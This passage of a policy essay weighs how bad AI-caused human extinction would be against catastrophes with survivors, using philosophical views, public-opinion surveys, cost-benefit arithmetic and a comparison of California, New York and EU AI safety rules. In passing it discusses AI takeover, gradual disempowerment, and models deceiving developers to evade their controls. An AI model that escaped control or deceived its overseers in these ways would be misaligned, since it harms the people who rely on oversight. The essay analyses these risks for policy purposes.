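A long future adds value only if it is good on balance. In a later book, Parfit wrote that our descendants "might" make it very good, and Mogensen points out that this is much weaker than saying they will. Future people might keep farming animals in terrible conditions, or treat conscious computer programs as tools. Human expansion could also displace wild animals, which could prevent a great deal of happiness if their lives are good, or a great deal of suffering if their lives are mostly bad.

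Doubt about this lowers *F*, but it may not lower the ratio much. If there is a 60% chance that the future is worth 1,000*N* and a 40% chance that it is worth minus 1,000*N*, *F* averages 200*N*, and extinction is still 9.8 times as bad as the death of half of humanity when *q* is 10%. The ratio falls sharply when the good and bad possibilities nearly balance. If *F* is minus half of *N*, the ratio is 1.1. If *F* is below minus *N*, extinction is an improvement under the formula (own calculation). Few people would accept that conclusion, but it follows from the total view if the future is expected to contain enough suffering.

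On the total view, extinction by AI can also be less bad than extinction by an asteroid, because the AI systems that replaced us might have happy lives. Someone who isn't reassured by this probably cares about something besides the amount of wellbeing.

### Valuing survival for other reasons

Scheffler (2018) argues in *Why Worry About Future Generations?* that our strongest reasons for wanting humanity to continue come from things we already value. In a review of the book, Greaves lists Scheffler's reasons as interest, love, valuation and reciprocity. The reason of interest is that many activities are worthwhile partly because people will be around long after us. For example, someone working on a cure that will take a century would have little reason to continue if no one were going to need it.

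Scheffler also considers a world like Habryka's, in which everyone becomes infertile but lives out a normal lifespan. Many people there would find their lives much emptier. People now alive would bear that loss, so it belongs in *N*.

Frick (2017) holds in *On the survival of humanity* that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and that trying to sustain it is the right response to that value. We might value a species or a great work of art in the same way, without thinking that the world needs as many of them as possible. Mogensen thinks that arguments for preserving what is already valuable support human survival less than their defenders claim.

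Ord adds an argument based on what past generations left us. Each generation inherits knowledge and institutions that it did not build. It can't return the favor to the dead, but it can pass on what they left and continue what they began. Ord also argues that humanity is significant because we may be the only beings who can understand the universe and act for moral reasons. Astronomers estimate that the observable universe contains about 10<sup>20</sup> Earth-like planets, but they have found no sign of life beyond Earth.

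On these arguments, survival has a value that need not grow with the number of future people, and that value can replace *F* in the formula. If humanity's survival matters as much as the lives of everyone now alive, and *q* is 10%, extinction is 3.3 times as bad as the death of half of humanity. The limit of 1/*q* still applies.

Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues instead that people who will probably exist already have rights against us, although weaker ones than people alive today. These rights give us a good reason to leave later generations a livable climate. It is less clear that they give us a reason to make sure there are later generations, because we can hardly violate the rights of people who never exist.

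Some philosophers, including Torbjörn Tännsjö, whom Chevalier cited, don't think extinction is bad in itself. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes three kinds of view. Some hold that extinction involves a further loss beyond the harm of dying out, "equivalence" views deny this, and others welcome extinction. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, argues that only the suffering, deaths and psychological trauma of existing people could make extinction wrong. As a contractualist, she judges acts by whether they can be justified to each person they affect, and she holds that people who never exist have no complaint. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, dispute her assumption that nonexistence can't harm anyone.

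Handfield expects that our descendants will eventually have impartial reasons to end the species, and that their main reasons to continue will be their own attachments and projects. But a peaceful ending in the distant future is very different from AI killing eight billion people who want to live. Someone who sets *F* at zero should still think those killings would be terrible, and the case for preventing them based on current lives is unaffected.

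### What people say when asked

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked the public a version of Parfit's question. They replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery more believable. About 83% of the British respondents who saw the basic version ranked the outcomes as Parfit did, with no catastrophe best and extinction worst. The researchers asked only those people which difference was greater, and 23% chose the difference between 80% dead and everyone dead.

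Other respondents saw different versions. The table shows the share in each group who judged extinction uniquely bad in this sense.

| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| With a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
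| Survivors recover and have a very long, wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people normally focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The zebra and sterilization results support this, since neither case has human deaths to focus on, although the American sterilization result could be due to chance. They also infer from the last row that people care how good the future would be.

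However, the last version changes more than that, because respondents read that humanity does recover, whereas in the reminder they read only that it could. In the formula, this raises *F* and sets *q* to zero. Some people who gave the ordinary answer may have understood the long term well but doubted that a world with 80% of its people dead would ever recover.

Among 28 people who had made reducing existential risk their top cause and ranked the outcomes as expected, 86% judged extinction uniquely bad without prompting. Advocates who appeal to the future that extinction would prevent therefore start from a belief that most of their audience doesn't share, at least until someone describes that future to them. Shulman and Thornley add that longtermist policies would require more of voters than voters would accept.

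Newer surveys suggest that people care about extinction, but not above everything else. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues report that about two-thirds of Americans in their samples said extinction within a century would be bad, and about a quarter said it would be neither good nor bad. The reasons respondents endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die.

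The median American respondent thought there was a 5% chance of extinction within a century and wanted the world to spend 11% of its income on reducing that risk. But when respondents ranked eight problems, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transportation and car crashes. Teaching people to multiply probabilities by consequences didn't change how they ranked extinction, so a formula that includes *F* may not persuade many of them either.

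## Which measures and laws depend on the distinction

Testing that catches dangerous AI systems before release and research on controlling them both make a takeover less likely, whether it would kill everyone or only some people. People who count only current lives and people who also value future generations can therefore support the same program, even if they disagree about how much to spend on it. They are more likely to disagree about which measure to prioritize when one mainly prevents deaths and another mainly helps humanity survive.

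| Measure | Effect on people now alive | Effect on later generations | Priority if future people count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on controlling AI, and testing | Prevents deaths in a takeover | Prevents extinction and permanent loss of control | Higher |
| Stopping AI-assisted pandemics | Prevents many deaths | Prevents extinction in the worst cases | Depends on how bad the pandemics would be |
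| Avoiding nuclear war | Prevents many deaths | Small, because survivors would probably recover | Lower |
| Refuges | Save only a small share of people | May let humanity recover | Much higher |
| Keeping people in control of government and the economy | Prevents few deaths, but protects liberty and perhaps income | May preserve the whole future | Much higher |

The distinction can matter even within AI safety. Suppose one program would prevent a takeover that kills 51% of people, and another would prevent an AI-assisted pandemic that kills 10%. If only current lives count, the programs are equally good when the pandemic is about five times as likely as the takeover. For a longtermist who thinks humanity has a 1% chance of never recovering from the pandemic and a 90% chance of never recovering from the takeover, the pandemic would have to be about 90 times as likely for the programs to be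 equally good (own calculation).

### Refuges

A refuge is a large, well-supplied shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Shulman and Thornley treat refuges as the main example of "pure longtermist goods," which do little for people alive today but improve humanity's long-term prospects.

Suppose a refuge holds 10,000 Americans, and there is a 0.1% chance that a catastrophe kills everyone outside it in the next decade. The refuge then saves ten lives on average, worth $142 million, or $14,200 per place. A place with years of food, power and filtered air would probably cost far more. But suppose humanity's survival matters as much as the lives of everyone now alive, and the occupants have a 50% chance of restarting civilization. The refuge is then worth another four million lives (own calculation).

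That larger figure depends on everyone outside the refuge dying. By Luisa Rodriguez's estimates, humanity would probably recover without a refuge if a catastrophe left scattered groups of survivors. An engineered pandemic might kill everyone outside a sealed shelter and nobody inside. A hostile AI that controlled the planet could probably find the shelter, so refuges protect better against pandemics than against AI takeover.

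### Nuclear war or AI

Toby Ord estimates a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century, a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war and a 10% chance of one from AI. The table compares a program that cuts the AI risk with one that cuts the nuclear risk by the same proportion. It assumes that a nuclear war would kill five-ninths of humanity (own calculation).

| Fraction killed by an AI catastrophe (*f*) | Value of the AI program relative to the nuclear one, in current lives | The same, in existential risk |
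|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 100 |
| 0.51 | 1.8 | 100 |
| 0.28 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 100 |

If *f*, the share of people an AI catastrophe would kill, is below about 28%, nuclear war is the greater danger to people now alive. Even if *f* is 51%, someone who counts only current lives should prefer the nuclear program if it cuts nuclear risk by twice the percentage that the AI program cuts AI risk. A longtermist would prefer the nuclear program only if it were a hundred times as effective. Shulman and Thornley therefore expect that a longtermist with a fixed budget would move money from nuclear risk to AI and pandemics.

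They also give reasons to move less of it. A nuclear war that humanity survived could leave it more vulnerable to the next disaster and worsen the societies that go on to shape the future. If a full-scale war added five percentage points to the later risk of existential catastrophe, the longtermist ratio would fall from 100 to about 29 (own calculation).

### Losing control without dying

The formula gives no value to preventing a takeover that would kill nobody, though longtermists may rank such a takeover with extinction.

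But living people can lose things other than their lives. The earlier willingness-to-pay model can be used to compare those losses with death. The person in it has $3 million to spend over the rest of their life and a VSL of $14.2 million. The table shows what share of humanity a catastrophe would have to kill to be as bad for this person as losing part of that money for certain (own calculation).

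| Share of lifetime spending lost | As bad as a catastrophe that kills |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2% of people |
| 25% | 6% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 90% | 49% |

Suppose each American would pay $300,000, a tenth of their lifetime spending, to keep living under a government that voters can remove. The loss could also be that much income instead of liberty. If the danger is ten years away and the discount rate is 7%, a $10 billion program pays for itself if it lowers the chance of disempowerment by about 1 in 5,000. That reduction is much larger than the 1 in 117,000 needed for extinction, but it is only 2% of Ord's ten-year risk from AI (own calculation).

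Nobody knows whether people would give up a tenth of their spending to keep self-government. Economists can use wages to estimate the price of a small risk of death, but they have no similar evidence for this. Higher income might even offset the loss, since Kulveit and colleagues think people could stay rich for a long time while losing influence. If AI doubled everyone's spending, the person in the model would gain several times more than they lost by giving up liberty worth a tenth of their spending (own calculation). Other losses to living people therefore fill the gap only if takeover makes people poor or if they care a lot about being in control.

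The kind of disempowerment also affects which measures a government should take. Research that makes AI systems obey their owners would help prevent a hostile takeover, but it would do much less to prevent gradual disempowerment, in which the systems could be perfectly obedient. Preventing that might take changes to taxes, competition law or the way governments use AI. There is almost no reason to make those changes if policy is judged only by the number of deaths it prevents.

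### Would ordinary policy do almost as well?

Despite these differences, Shulman and Thornley claim that if the American government funded every catastrophe measure that passes a cost-benefit test, it would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a "strong longtermist policy" would. They use that term for a policy that treats the loss of all later generations as an enormous moral disaster.

The first argument is that longtermist and ordinary policy priorities overlap. AI safety and pandemic prevention are among most longtermists' top priorities, and the best measures in both fields are also cheap ways to save people now alive. Spending was also very low when this argument was published. The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, much of it poorly suited to the worst biological threats. Governments following an ordinary policy would therefore fund the most effective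 measures, and a longtermist policy would mainly add less effective ones.

Those additions would achieve even less because many measures reduce the same risks. Safer laboratories leave fewer outbreaks for a monitoring network to catch, as in the earlier example where the second measure removed only half as much risk as the first. International agreements could narrow the gap further by making more measures worthwhile for the countries that share their cost. Shulman and Thornley count the move away from fossil fuels among these measures, because climate change could cause conflict and leave the world less able to withstand other disasters.

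They don't estimate the size of the remaining gap, which depends on how quickly the returns to spending fall. Suppose the world spends $100 million a year on AI safety, an ordinary policy would raise that to $10 billion, and a longtermist one would raise it to $300 billion. If each doubling of spending removes half as much risk as the doubling before, the ordinary policy achieves 99% of the longtermist reduction. If each doubling removes the same amount, which was Lifland's best guess for AI safety, the figure is only about 57% (own calculation). The claim is much more likely to hold for pandemics, where officials know which measures to buy first.

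Ord thought the gap would be wider than the paper suggests. In an online discussion of the paper, he argued that a government would probably reject some parts of the $400 billion package if it tested each one separately, and that smaller or poorer countries would buy much less. He added that international agreements are notoriously hard to reach, even when every party would gain.

Thornley replied that the inputs were deliberately cautious and that each measure might well pass with more reasonable ones. He cited the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as a precedent for agreements. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the United States had reason to cut the harmful chemicals even if no other country did, and it gained more when others joined. That precedent fits safety research better than limits on AI development, which could make a country lose its lead.

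### What voters would accept

Shulman and Thornley also think a strong longtermist policy would ask too much of people now alive. If losing all future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, even a tiny reduction in the risk justifies enormous sacrifices. A government that followed this reasoning might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly risky research. It might build underground colonies, keep the residents permanently cut off from everyone else, and train them to restart civilization. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Very cautious regulation could also delay cures for diseases.

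They call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that a democratic government could not adopt it and keep it. A cost-benefit policy requires less, because it starts from what citizens would pay for their own safety. For the same reason, they object to a method they find in Matheny's paper. The method counts future people when calculating what a program achieves per dollar, then compares the result with thresholds that governments use for living patients. They say a government that funded every program that passed this test would spend more than most voters would accept.

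Ord disagreed that longtermism has these consequences. Someone can believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still think there are limits to what a government may demand of the present generation. Many people already believe something similar about foreigners. He doubted that any serious longtermist wanted to ignore those limits or what voters would accept.

His own budget proposals were modest. He estimated that the world spends less than 0.001% of its income on existential risks. He wanted to increase that at least a hundredfold, enough to exceed what the world spends on ice cream, and perhaps eventually to 1% of income. For the United States, a hundredfold increase would be at most $31 billion a year, less than the $40 billion that Shulman and Thornley recommend. Spending 1% would be nearly eight times their figure (own calculation).

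Thornley answered that the paper was criticizing one well-known argument, which multiplies a huge future population by the value of each life. He accepted that other longtermist arguments don't have this problem, but said a government can't use them to work out how much a program must reduce risk per billion dollars to be worth funding. For example, Ord's target of spending more than the world spends on ice cream is memorable, but an official couldn't use it to decide which program to reject.

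They also disagreed about the word "unacceptable." Ord preferred "infeasible," because voters elect leaders partly to act on ideals that the public doesn't yet share, as some did in ending slavery. He gave the example of a $10 million safety program that saves a tenth of a life on average. That is $100 million per life, about seven times the official value (own calculation), yet hardly anyone would call the program undemocratic. Thornley agreed about small programs but still thought it would be wrong, as well as impractical, for a government to impose heavy costs far beyond what citizens would willingly pay.

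Ord's most practical objection was that cost-benefit analysis bores many voters and politicians and repels others, while concern for later generations can motivate them. Thornley did not dispute this. He wanted governments to use cost-benefit analysis to decide which measures to fund, and he was happy for advocates to win support for those measures with longtermist arguments.

### Five dollars each

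An ordinary policy would still leave out refuges, unless citizens want to pay for them. Shulman and Thornley therefore propose that governments count what people are willing to pay for moral reasons. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each for humanity's long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year, which they think is enough for extensive refuges.

The method comes from a 2017 article by Sunstein and Eric Posner. They argue that people are worse off when something they care about morally goes wrong, so an analyst should count what they would pay to prevent it. American agencies have occasionally done this. When the Justice Department wrote rules on access to public buildings, it noted that the benefits would justify the costs if people who don't use wheelchairs valued access for those who do at pennies each. In 1989 a federal appeals court rejected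 a measure of environmental damage because it left out the value people place on wilderness they may never visit.

A common objection is that counting concern for others distorts the result. If I value your safety, I may also mind the taxes you pay for it, and counting only my concern for your safety overstates the program's net benefit. This matters less for refuges, because the future people who benefit won't pay for them. Another objection is that donors should pay for their own moral causes, but many people would contribute only if everyone else did too, which a government can arrange.

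Finding out what people would pay is harder. Shulman and Thornley chose $5 as an illustration, and survey results about extinction are inconsistent. If the world spent the 11% of its income that the median American wanted in the survey by Coleman and colleagues, the American share would be about $3.4 trillion a year, about 2,000 times what $5 from each American would raise (own calculation). Yet respondents also ranked extinction below most of the other problems on their list.

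Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to accept this limit in private as well as in public. In their view, longtermists can try to persuade citizens to care more about the future but shouldn't lobby for spending beyond what citizens will support. Otherwise, people might suspect longtermists of planning to impose large sacrifices once they have power, and might refuse to cooperate even on measures that would benefit everyone.

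### Fifty deaths, or one

Lawmakers have written AI safety rules without settling whether the case for them needs extinction. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced AI model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

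New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Lawmakers amended the threshold to match California's, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The EU's AI Act sets no minimum number of deaths for "systemic risk", its gravest category. *Article 3* defines the term by large effects on health, safety, rights or society as a whole. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details, and following it is one way for companies to comply with the Act.

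| Rules | Threshold for the gravest category of risk | Smallest physical harm a company must report | Deadline for that report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | One injury, if theft of a model, tampering or loss of control caused it | 15 days |
| New York | The same | The same | 72 hours |
| EU code | No number | Serious harm to one person's health | 15 days, or 10 for a death |

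Fifty people are about one in every 160 million people alive. At the official American value of a life, their lives are worth $710 million, so the two state thresholds, for deaths and for damage, are roughly consistent (own calculation). These rules apply to a company even if it shows that its model would leave most of humanity alive.

A drawback of the low threshold is that the state laws put very different disasters in the same category. A 1-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths, while a 1-in-10 chance of killing 60 people means six (own calculation). A company might argue that the first risk is too remote to be "material," even though its expected death toll is far higher.

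The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closer to cost-benefit reasoning, because it calls for companies to consider both the probability and the severity of harm and to match their precautions to the risk. It also calls for caution where there is too little scientific evidence for a full assessment. The US Environmental Protection Agency took nearly the opposite approach when it stopped assigning a dollar value to deaths from air pollution because its estimates were uncertain.

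The rules also differ on disempowerment. California and New York require a company to report when a model deceives it to evade the company's controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even when nobody is hurt. But a gradual loss of human influence falls outside their definition of catastrophic risk, because it would involve no single incident and might injure no one. The EU code requires companies to assess the risk of people losing the ability to direct, change or shut down a model, whatever the death toll. It also lists threats to democracy and the concentration of power among the risks to consider. The code therefore covers more of the danger, but it regulates one company's model at a time, and gradual disempowerment would come from many models doing what their owners asked.

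### When officials mention extinction

Officials rarely mention extinction when they justify these rules. California's law, as reproduced by AGORA, opens with findings that mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* quotes a report with a similar list. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a European Commission press release that cites chemical and biological weapons, fundamental rights and loss of control. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published before that year's AI summit, lists misuse, loss of control and "societal harms".

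Loss of control could lead to extinction, so these lists don't rule it out. But someone who thinks everyone would die and someone who expects a few hundred deaths can support the same law. This helps the law's sponsors, who need votes from legislators who disagree about how bad AI could get.

There are exceptions. The Australian minister mentioned earlier gave a whole lecture on the economics of human extinction. The US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022. According to ProPublica's *S.4488* (2022), the Senate version covered events that could "significantly harm, set back, or destroy human civilization," which would include both extinction and many disasters with survivors. The final Act required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess the danger.

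RAND (2024) did the assessment for them. It covers catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years from AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Its AI chapter also discusses human disempowerment, so Congress received an analysis of an outcome that a count of deaths would not capture. The 30-year window also limits how much the case for prevention depends on later generations. By the earlier calculation, about half of the years of life saved by preventing a catastrophe even at the very end of the window would belong to Americans who are alive now. But the Act requires an assessment, and a government can assess a risk without spending much to reduce it.

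### What governments have spent

The case for the first public spending on AI safety hardly depends on extinction. In 2023 Britain gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. At the official British value of £1.8 million per life, that money pays for itself if it prevents 56 expected deaths. Lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in 1.2 million would be enough, as would lowering the chance of a disaster that kills half of all people by 1 in 600,000 (own calculation). Britain could easily justify this spending, though it could not justify paying for the whole $400 billion package alone.

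The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million in grants for AI safety research the same year. At $14.2 million per life, the grants pay for themselves if they lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 240 million, or the chance of an incident that kills 50 Americans by about three percentage points (own calculation).
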